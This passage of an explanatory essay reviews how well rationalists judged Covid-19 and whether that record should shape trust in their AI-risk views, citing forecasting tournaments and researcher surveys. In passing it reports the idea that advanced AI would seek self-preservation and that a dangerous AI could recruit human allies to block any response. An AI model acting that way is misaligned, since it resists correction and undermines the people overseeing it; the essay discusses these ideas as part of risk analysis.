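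Even a small effect can be worth having in an epidemic, because it compounds. Suppose masks cut the number of people each patient infects by 10%. After five rounds of infection, the number of new cases would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what it would otherwise have been. But if each patient would infect 2.5 others without masks, a 10% cut still leaves 2.25, and the epidemic keeps growing. Alexander's modest conclusion has therefore held up well, and better than either the agencies' early advice or the claim that masks alone could have stopped the virus.

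### Lewis's criticism

Gregory Lewis, who had defended epistemic modesty in 2017, was acting head of a biosecurity research group at Oxford by April 2020. *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with him published on 17 April by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises effective altruists on careers. Lewis thought effective altruists had behaved responsibly, but said that much of their discussion took place in a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity", and that other specialists he knew felt the same.

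Lewis complained that people were slowly rediscovering what was in the textbooks, including two standard problems in estimating how deadly a disease is. Suppose doctors have confirmed 1,000 cases, of whom 20 have died, 480 have recovered and 500 are still ill. Dividing 20 by 1,000 gives a death rate of 2%, but if another 20 of those still ill die, the rate among confirmed cases is 4%. If testing finds only one infection in five, and the undetected ones are all mild, those 40 deaths come from 5,000 infections, and the death rate among everyone infected is 0.8%. Epidemiologists learn early in their training to correct for both problems. Lewis thought amateurs would have saved time by opening a textbook, and was annoyed to see them suggest that Britain's chief medical officer, a former professor of public health, might not know such things.

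Lewis also thought that people could be right for bad reasons. Many effective altruists had condemned the British government's first plan, which was to slow the epidemic rather than suppress it. He accepted that they might prove correct, but compared them to a stopped clock because they had not considered the difficulties the government's advisers were weighing. Even if they were right about this plan, readers would have little reason to expect their next piece of advice to be good.

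Masks are a fair test of this criticism, because Lewis used them as an example. He leaned towards medical masks for the public but thought cloth ones risky, since people would not wash them often enough and would wear them damp and contaminated. He cited a trial in which health workers given cloth masks did worse than the comparison group, but admitted that many in that group had worn medical masks, so nobody could tell whether the cloth masks did harm or the medical masks helped. He suspected that most of the effective altruists recommending cloth masks had not read the research.

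The trial in Bangladesh partly supports Lewis, since it found clearer benefits from surgical masks than from cloth ones, but it gave no sign that cloth masks did harm. His worry also rested on the mistaken belief that the virus spread mostly by contact. When the interview appeared, the CDC had been recommending cloth coverings for two weeks, so the amateurs, unlike the specialist, agreed with the agency. Alexander had read the trials and drawn a cautious conclusion, as Lewis wanted. Lewis's complaint applies to people who gave advice without doing that work, and he was probably right that there were many.

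### What others had not worked out

In April 2020 Yudkowsky asked what people who had seen the pandemic coming now knew that others had not yet worked out, and suggested eight answers. One was that masks work, though he conceded that most others had realised this by then.

The idea he put first was that a larger initial dose of the virus causes a worse illness. If so, doctors might protect people by deliberately infecting them with a tiny dose. He called trials of this hugely urgent, but nobody ran them. British researchers infected volunteers in 2021 but gave everyone the same small dose, so they could not compare doses. The idea remains unproven in people, and the arrival of vaccines in December 2020 removed most of the reason to test it.

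Yudkowsky also argued that challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the virus, would save lives on balance. The proposal was sensible, but specialists had already made it. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Lewis described a paper on the subject by Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith. Ordinary trials produced vaccines before the British challenge study had infected anyone, so nobody knows how much time challenge trials would have saved.

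He wrote that ventilators no longer looked so important because they saved only 15% of the patients on them. That figure was probably far too low. In RECOVERY, a large British trial, 41% of ventilated patients who received the usual care died within 28 days, as did 29% of those who also received the steroid dexamethasone, although some of the survivors might have lived without a ventilator. Doctors did come to rely on ventilators less, so he was right about the direction of change.

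None of these four points was both correct and new to specialists. The claims that other users added in a LessWrong discussion of the list also varied in quality. They included the careful estimate of the death rate, but also high hopes for chloroquine. Trials soon found that hydroxychloroquine, a close relative, did not help hospital patients. People who remember only the death rate estimate will overrate the forum.

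### A forecast that failed

In one of the most prominent predictions in his updates, Mowshowitz warned on 24 December 2020 that the more infectious variant found in England would probably take over in the United States. He said it could cause a huge wave of infections between March and May, before enough people were vaccinated.

The variant did become the most common one in the country by early April, but the wave did not come. New cases rose from roughly 55,000 a day in mid-March to 70,000 in mid-April, compared with about 250,000 at the January peak, and then fell quickly. In July 2021 Mowshowitz added a note to the top of the post saying that the wave had not happened, and that nothing the newer Delta variant did would make the forecast correct.

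Rochelle Walensky, the head of the CDC, made a similar mistake with more evidence in front of her when she told reporters on 29 March 2021 that she had a feeling of "impending doom" as cases rose. Mowshowitz's mistake therefore does not show that he was a worse guide than the agency, but a reader who had chosen him for his record in 2020 could still have spent the winter preparing for a disaster that never arrived. He corrected the forecast promptly and publicly, which is a reason to trust him more than a forecaster who doesn't acknowledge such mistakes.

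### Choosing whom to trust

Alexander preferred Mowshowitz's advice to the CDC's, but he did not believe that Mowshowitz knew more than the agency. In *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* he compared this to his own experience running a small database of psychiatric drugs. He thought his database was more useful than WebMD, a medical website with a million readers a day, although he claimed no greater expertise than its staff. WebMD's lists of side effects for aspirin and warfarin are so alike that a reader could hardly tell that warfarin is far more dangerous. Alexander guessed that the company avoided calling any drug safe in case somebody died and the family sued, while he could be frank because he was too small to be worth suing.

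Alexander thought the same pressures act on a health agency, so putting a good blogger in charge would not help. As director of the CDC, Mowshowitz would either learn to play politics and lose his advantage, or offend so many people that the president would have to dismiss him or suffer serious political damage for keeping him. A follow-up, *Journalism and Legible Expertise*, applied the idea to newspapers. An expert can easily say on Twitter that regulators should approve a vaccine faster. To print that opinion, a reporter needs an expert who will give an interview, and many experts stay silent because they do not know which reporters to trust.

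Alexander saw that he might be remembering the bloggers' successes and forgetting their failures. He argued that the same few bloggers had kept being right, and that he had trusted them beforehand. His defence is stronger than if he had chosen them afterwards, but he published no count of how often they were right and wrong, so readers had to rely on his account.

The choice was hard even for David Manheim, who had written about influenza pandemics in his dissertation and discussed preparations with senior people at the CDC. In mid-2020 he published a list of his mistakes on LessWrong. He had been privately concerned in January but did not say until early March that the United States should expect large numbers of deaths. He had also dismissed masks. When two LessWrong users attacked the CDC's advice, he called their post dangerous and asked the site to take it down, but he later apologised.

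His expertise contributed to some of these errors. Because he knew the CDC's plans, he assumed it would carry them out, and he took its calm as a sign that it was ready. He also trusted the superforecasters' combined estimate more than the judgment of worried individuals, and still thought this was usually the right policy. The epidemiologists he followed on Twitter were slower than he was. One reader defended the superforecasters, saying that a group's median shows only that more than half of its members were too optimistic, and that some had been much more worried. But an outsider who sees only the median cannot tell which members those were.

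Manheim still thought the amateurs had been wrong about some things. He believed that people who bought up medical masks in February and March had deprived hospitals of them, and that some rationalists' plans to disinfect rooms with bleach and ozone had been dangerous. He also thought the world would be much worse if people ignored epidemiologists more often.

For some years Manheim had tried to correct his own judgment by giving more weight to other rationalists' views, and he believed this had helped him notice his mistakes sooner. A reader warned that if everyone in the community did the same, they would copy one another and too few would check the evidence themselves. Manheim agreed that this was a real danger.

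## How the Covid record was used in arguments about AI

Rationalists had worried about advanced AI for about two decades before the pandemic, and some of them soon drew two conclusions about it from Covid. The first was that outsiders had judged Covid better than the experts did, so experts' dismissal of the danger from AI should carry less weight. The second was that governments would probably act too late on AI, because they had done so with a disaster that people had foreseen. The second conclusion rests on the governments' record rather than the rationalists', so it could be right even if no rationalist had noticed the virus before April.

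### Governments and false alarms

In February 2020, Wei Dai asked in the *Open & Welcome Thread*, where he also reported his bet on the stock market, whether anyone else saw in the outbreak how a "future existential accident", one that could end humanity, would play out. He expected governments to wait for clear evidence until it was too late, because acting early is expensive and looks like an overreaction if nothing happens. Every earlier alarm would also have been false, as he thought the alarms over SARS, Ebola and recent flu pandemics had been.

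Other users recalled that in 1976 the United States ran a mass vaccination programme against a swine flu pandemic that never came, which damaged the standing of public health. Critics later accused the WHO of overreacting to the swine flu of 2009. One commenter thought such precautions might have been justified by the odds, but that officials must still consider that the public trusts them less after each false alarm. A household that buys rice because of a 10% chance of disaster does not risk losing public trust.

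Dai qualified his view after central banks rescued the markets. He observed that governments can react fast to a kind of crisis they have experienced before, as Asian countries had with SARS and the United States had with the 2008 financial crisis. This is somewhat reassuring about AI if the first AI disaster is small enough to learn from.

In May 2020, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used Covid to argue that a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years rather than days, would not go well by default unless institutions improved. Many people found this scenario reassuring because societies could learn from smaller problems, notice warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Krakovna replied that Covid had offered the same opportunities. Governments had SARS to learn from, and Western countries had at least a month's warning from China,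 yet in March people were still comparing the virus to flu.

Dai agreed and was more pessimistic. He expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, and thought a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to block any response. He also doubted that reform would help, since everyone knows politics works badly and someone would already have made the easy fixes. But he had held this pessimism before the pandemic, which mainly showed him in more detail how coordination fails. Krakovna called Covid a minor update to her assessment of AI risk, because the response to it had only mildly surprised her.

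Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, drew a narrower lesson, according to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He thought AI would require some government to perform better than any ever had, and that Covid was probably the last comparable chance to see whether effective altruists could bring that about. He did not think Covid proved that governments were incapable of doing anything right. The strength of his argument depends on how hard effective altruists tried. If Dominic Cummings's account is accurate, rationalist writers helped change one government's policy without much of a campaign.

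Another LessWrong user objected that sensible responses were clearly possible, and named Taiwan, Vietnam, New Zealand, Iceland, Australia and Czechia as countries that had mostly acted well early on. The reply was that experience with SARS might explain the good responses, and that no country will have comparable experience with AI. The SARS explanation is plausible for Taiwan and Vietnam, but SARS hardly touched Iceland or New Zealand.

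There is now some direct evidence about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters that closed on 10 June 2026. The median member of each group gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the survey's definition, because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can intervene before an AI disaster on the scale of Covid. Most of the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) still thought AI governance was failing. One of their main fears was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to supervise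 them, a different problem from officials' fear of false alarms.

### Whom to believe

The conclusion about whom to believe usually appears as an aside. One user replying to Dai's comment complained that people dismiss any danger that sounds childish because they want to seem serious, and gave pandemics, nuclear war and AI as the most striking examples. If that is right, whatever misled people about Covid may also mislead them about AI. The user offered no evidence that the desire to seem serious had misled epidemiologists or AI researchers in particular.

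One EA Forum writer, considering what the pandemic implied for epistemic modesty, was inclined to give somewhat more trust to non-experts' inside views and to a moderate form of "Rationalist/EA exceptionalism", the idea that these communities judge unusually well. But the writer also worried that the people who warned early about Covid might have been right by chance, since most of their early warnings might turn out to be wrong.

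A commenter on *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early* noted that people sometimes use claimed successes like this one, explicitly or implicitly, to support concern about AI. The commenter wanted similar audits of other claimed successes, including cryptocurrency, prediction markets and the prediction that AI would keep improving as models got larger. Each audit would establish what people had said beforehand, how specific it was, and whether others were saying the same. Someone who had been around effective altruism since about 2009 replied that the successes were mostly selective memory, particularly on AI. This reply was an impression, and nobody in the exchange carried out an audit.

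A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much an early warning could prove. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the rationalist community judges such dangers better than its peers, and that a community with better judgment has a 60% chance of warning early about a pandemic, while an ordinary one has a 30% chance. Of 100 such communities, 20 judge better, and 12 of those warn early. The other 80 are ordinary, and 24 of them warn early. So 12 of the 36 that warn early, or 33%, judge better. Only the ratio between 60% and 30% matters here, so any early warning that is twice as likely from a better community would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 33%.

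If the warning was not early, the same assumptions lower the probability to 12.5%, because 8 of the 64 communities that fail to warn early are better ones and 56 are ordinary. If the dated record cannot show whether the rationalists were ahead of comparable people, the probability should stay near 20%.

The ratio may also be less than two to one, because a community that raises many alarms will catch a real disaster whether or not it judges well. If ordinary but alarm-prone communities had a 50% chance of warning early, the warning would raise a 20% estimate only to 23%. A correct warning from a few members is also stronger evidence about their own judgment than about that of everyone who reads the same forum. One participant recalled a rationalist forecasting tournament in mid-January 2020 in which only one person thought Covid more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

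Even a reader who reached 33% would have learned mostly about epidemics. In early 2020 epidemiologists had a mature theory of how infections spread, and forecasters could check public case counts every day and find out within weeks if they were wrong. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a global catastrophe, researchers disagree about how one would happen, and someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 gets little feedback along the way. Much of the rationalists' success on Covid also consisted of listening early to worried specialists, a useful skill but a different one from being right when most specialists disagree.

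An argument in the other direction is that rationalists might well be better on AI than on Covid, because they had thought about AI for many years and about viruses for only a few weeks. In that case, their record on AI is better evidence than their record on Covid.

### Counting the misses

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) examined part of Yudkowsky's track record but did not discuss Covid. Yudkowsky had begun to write as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because of Yudkowsky's reputation.

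Garfinkel listed predictions that had gone wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. In a debate with Robin Hanson in 2008, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing a program that would improve itself and soon transform the world, without needing much computing power. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had stressed more. (Hanson had his own miss, having praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.)

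Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserved no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. He admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a complete list would look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. By the same reasoning, someone who counts Yudkowsky's early worry about Covid in his favour should also count the nanotechnology forecast against him. In the illustrative calculation, a failed prediction that is half as likely from a good judge as from an ordinary one would bring 33% back down to 20%.

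Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that a mixed record comes with doing original work. People who make no bold claims have no embarrassing misses, and Yudkowsky had persuaded much of the EA community that AI risk mattered. Ngo thought the purpose of deference was to find out which ideas to take seriously. He would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and then give his general outlook substantial weight. For example, if Yudkowsky gives his central claims 90% and other researchers give them 10%, one might halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, twice the other researchers' figure.

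Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact probabilities can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it helps in half of them, so the same work is 5,000 times as valuable. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs good probabilities as well as good ideas. An early warning about a virus is poor evidence that someone can judge whether the risk from AI is 50% or 99.99%.

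### The comparison in 2026

By 2026 the most prominent comparison with Covid came from outside the rationalist community. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs the AI company OthersideAI, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He argued that AI was at the same stage and would be much bigger than Covid. His evidence came from his own job, in which he described an app in plain English, left the computer for four hours, and returned to find it built and tested. He advised readers to save money and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI.

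Shumer used Covid to explain why a true warning can sound absurd. He did not mention rationalists or ask anyone to distrust experts. The comparison does not support his claims about what AI can do, because false warnings also sound absurd and begin with a few people talking.

Chilson and Frazier (2026) answered him nine days later in the business magazine *Fortune*, which had published a version of his essay. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Kevin Frazier works on AI and law at the University of Texas. They agreed that AI could do complex work at record speed, but thought that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people and push legislators towards restrictions. They preferred to describe AI as a tool that anyone can use, and gave the example of a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him life-saving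 care. They objected mainly to the comparison's effect on readers, and offered little evidence on whether jobs will disappear as fast as Shumer expects.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made a case for trusting the community itself. At an effective altruism conference in 2015, he was dismayed to find so many people talking about AI, and he wrote an article saying so. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, called this an obvious mistake. The people he met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Matthews now trusts people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He mentions Covid once, as an example of how unprepared businesses are for rapid change. He now works for the former Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety.

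This is better evidence about AI than anything from 2020, because the predictions were about AI and were unusual at the time. Matthews also cites recent forecasts, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. But these successes show that the community was right about how important AI would become and how fast it would improve, not that it is right about the danger. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply by henryaj, added that being right about a danger can make it worse. Several effective altruists who feared AI took important jobs at the companies developing it. The reply compared them to virologists who correctly saw that viruses were dangerous and whose experiments may have caused the pandemic, though the origin of Covid remains disputed.

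### How forecasts of AI have scored

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to resolve, four of which concerned AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

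| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This supports Matthews's view that people who expected fast progress deserved a better hearing, but it does not support preferring clever generalists to specialists, since the specialists did better. Many of the tournament's specialists also had ties to effective altruism, so the table does not compare that community with outside experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical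 individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

Forecasters did better over a single year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

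Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact more than experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated the likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

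The tournament is also the most direct test of whether a good record on small questions should earn trust on large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero. The test is limited, because only a few questions concerned AI and participants' scores did not differ much. But if accuracy on AI benchmarks is such a poor guide to whose fears are justified, a good record on Covid in 2020 should be an even poorer one.

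### What AI researchers think of the risk

The argument from Covid also assumes that AI experts dismiss the danger, and many do not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Three differently worded questions produced this median and a fourth produced 10%, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

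A newer study is compatible with this result, although it seems to contradict it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while the most common answers were malicious use, other misuse and misinformation. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues criticised earlier surveys for demanding probabilities, which they thought hid researchers' uncertainty.

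*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they were unconcerned because they had never encountered the arguments, which would be a reason to discount their view. Or they may have thought the danger implausible and so never read about it.

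A reader who defers to the median researcher's estimate of 5% already has a reason to take precautions, as Alexander's reasoning about small probabilities implies. Whom the reader believes affects how far above 5% to go. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a reader weights this 25% by the probability that the community judges better than its peers, and gives the remaining weight to the researchers' 5%. At the original probability of 20%, the reader's estimate of the risk is 9%. If the Covid warning was early and the skill carries over fully to AI, that probability rises to 33% and the estimate to about 12%. If the warning was not early, the estimate falls to 7.5%.
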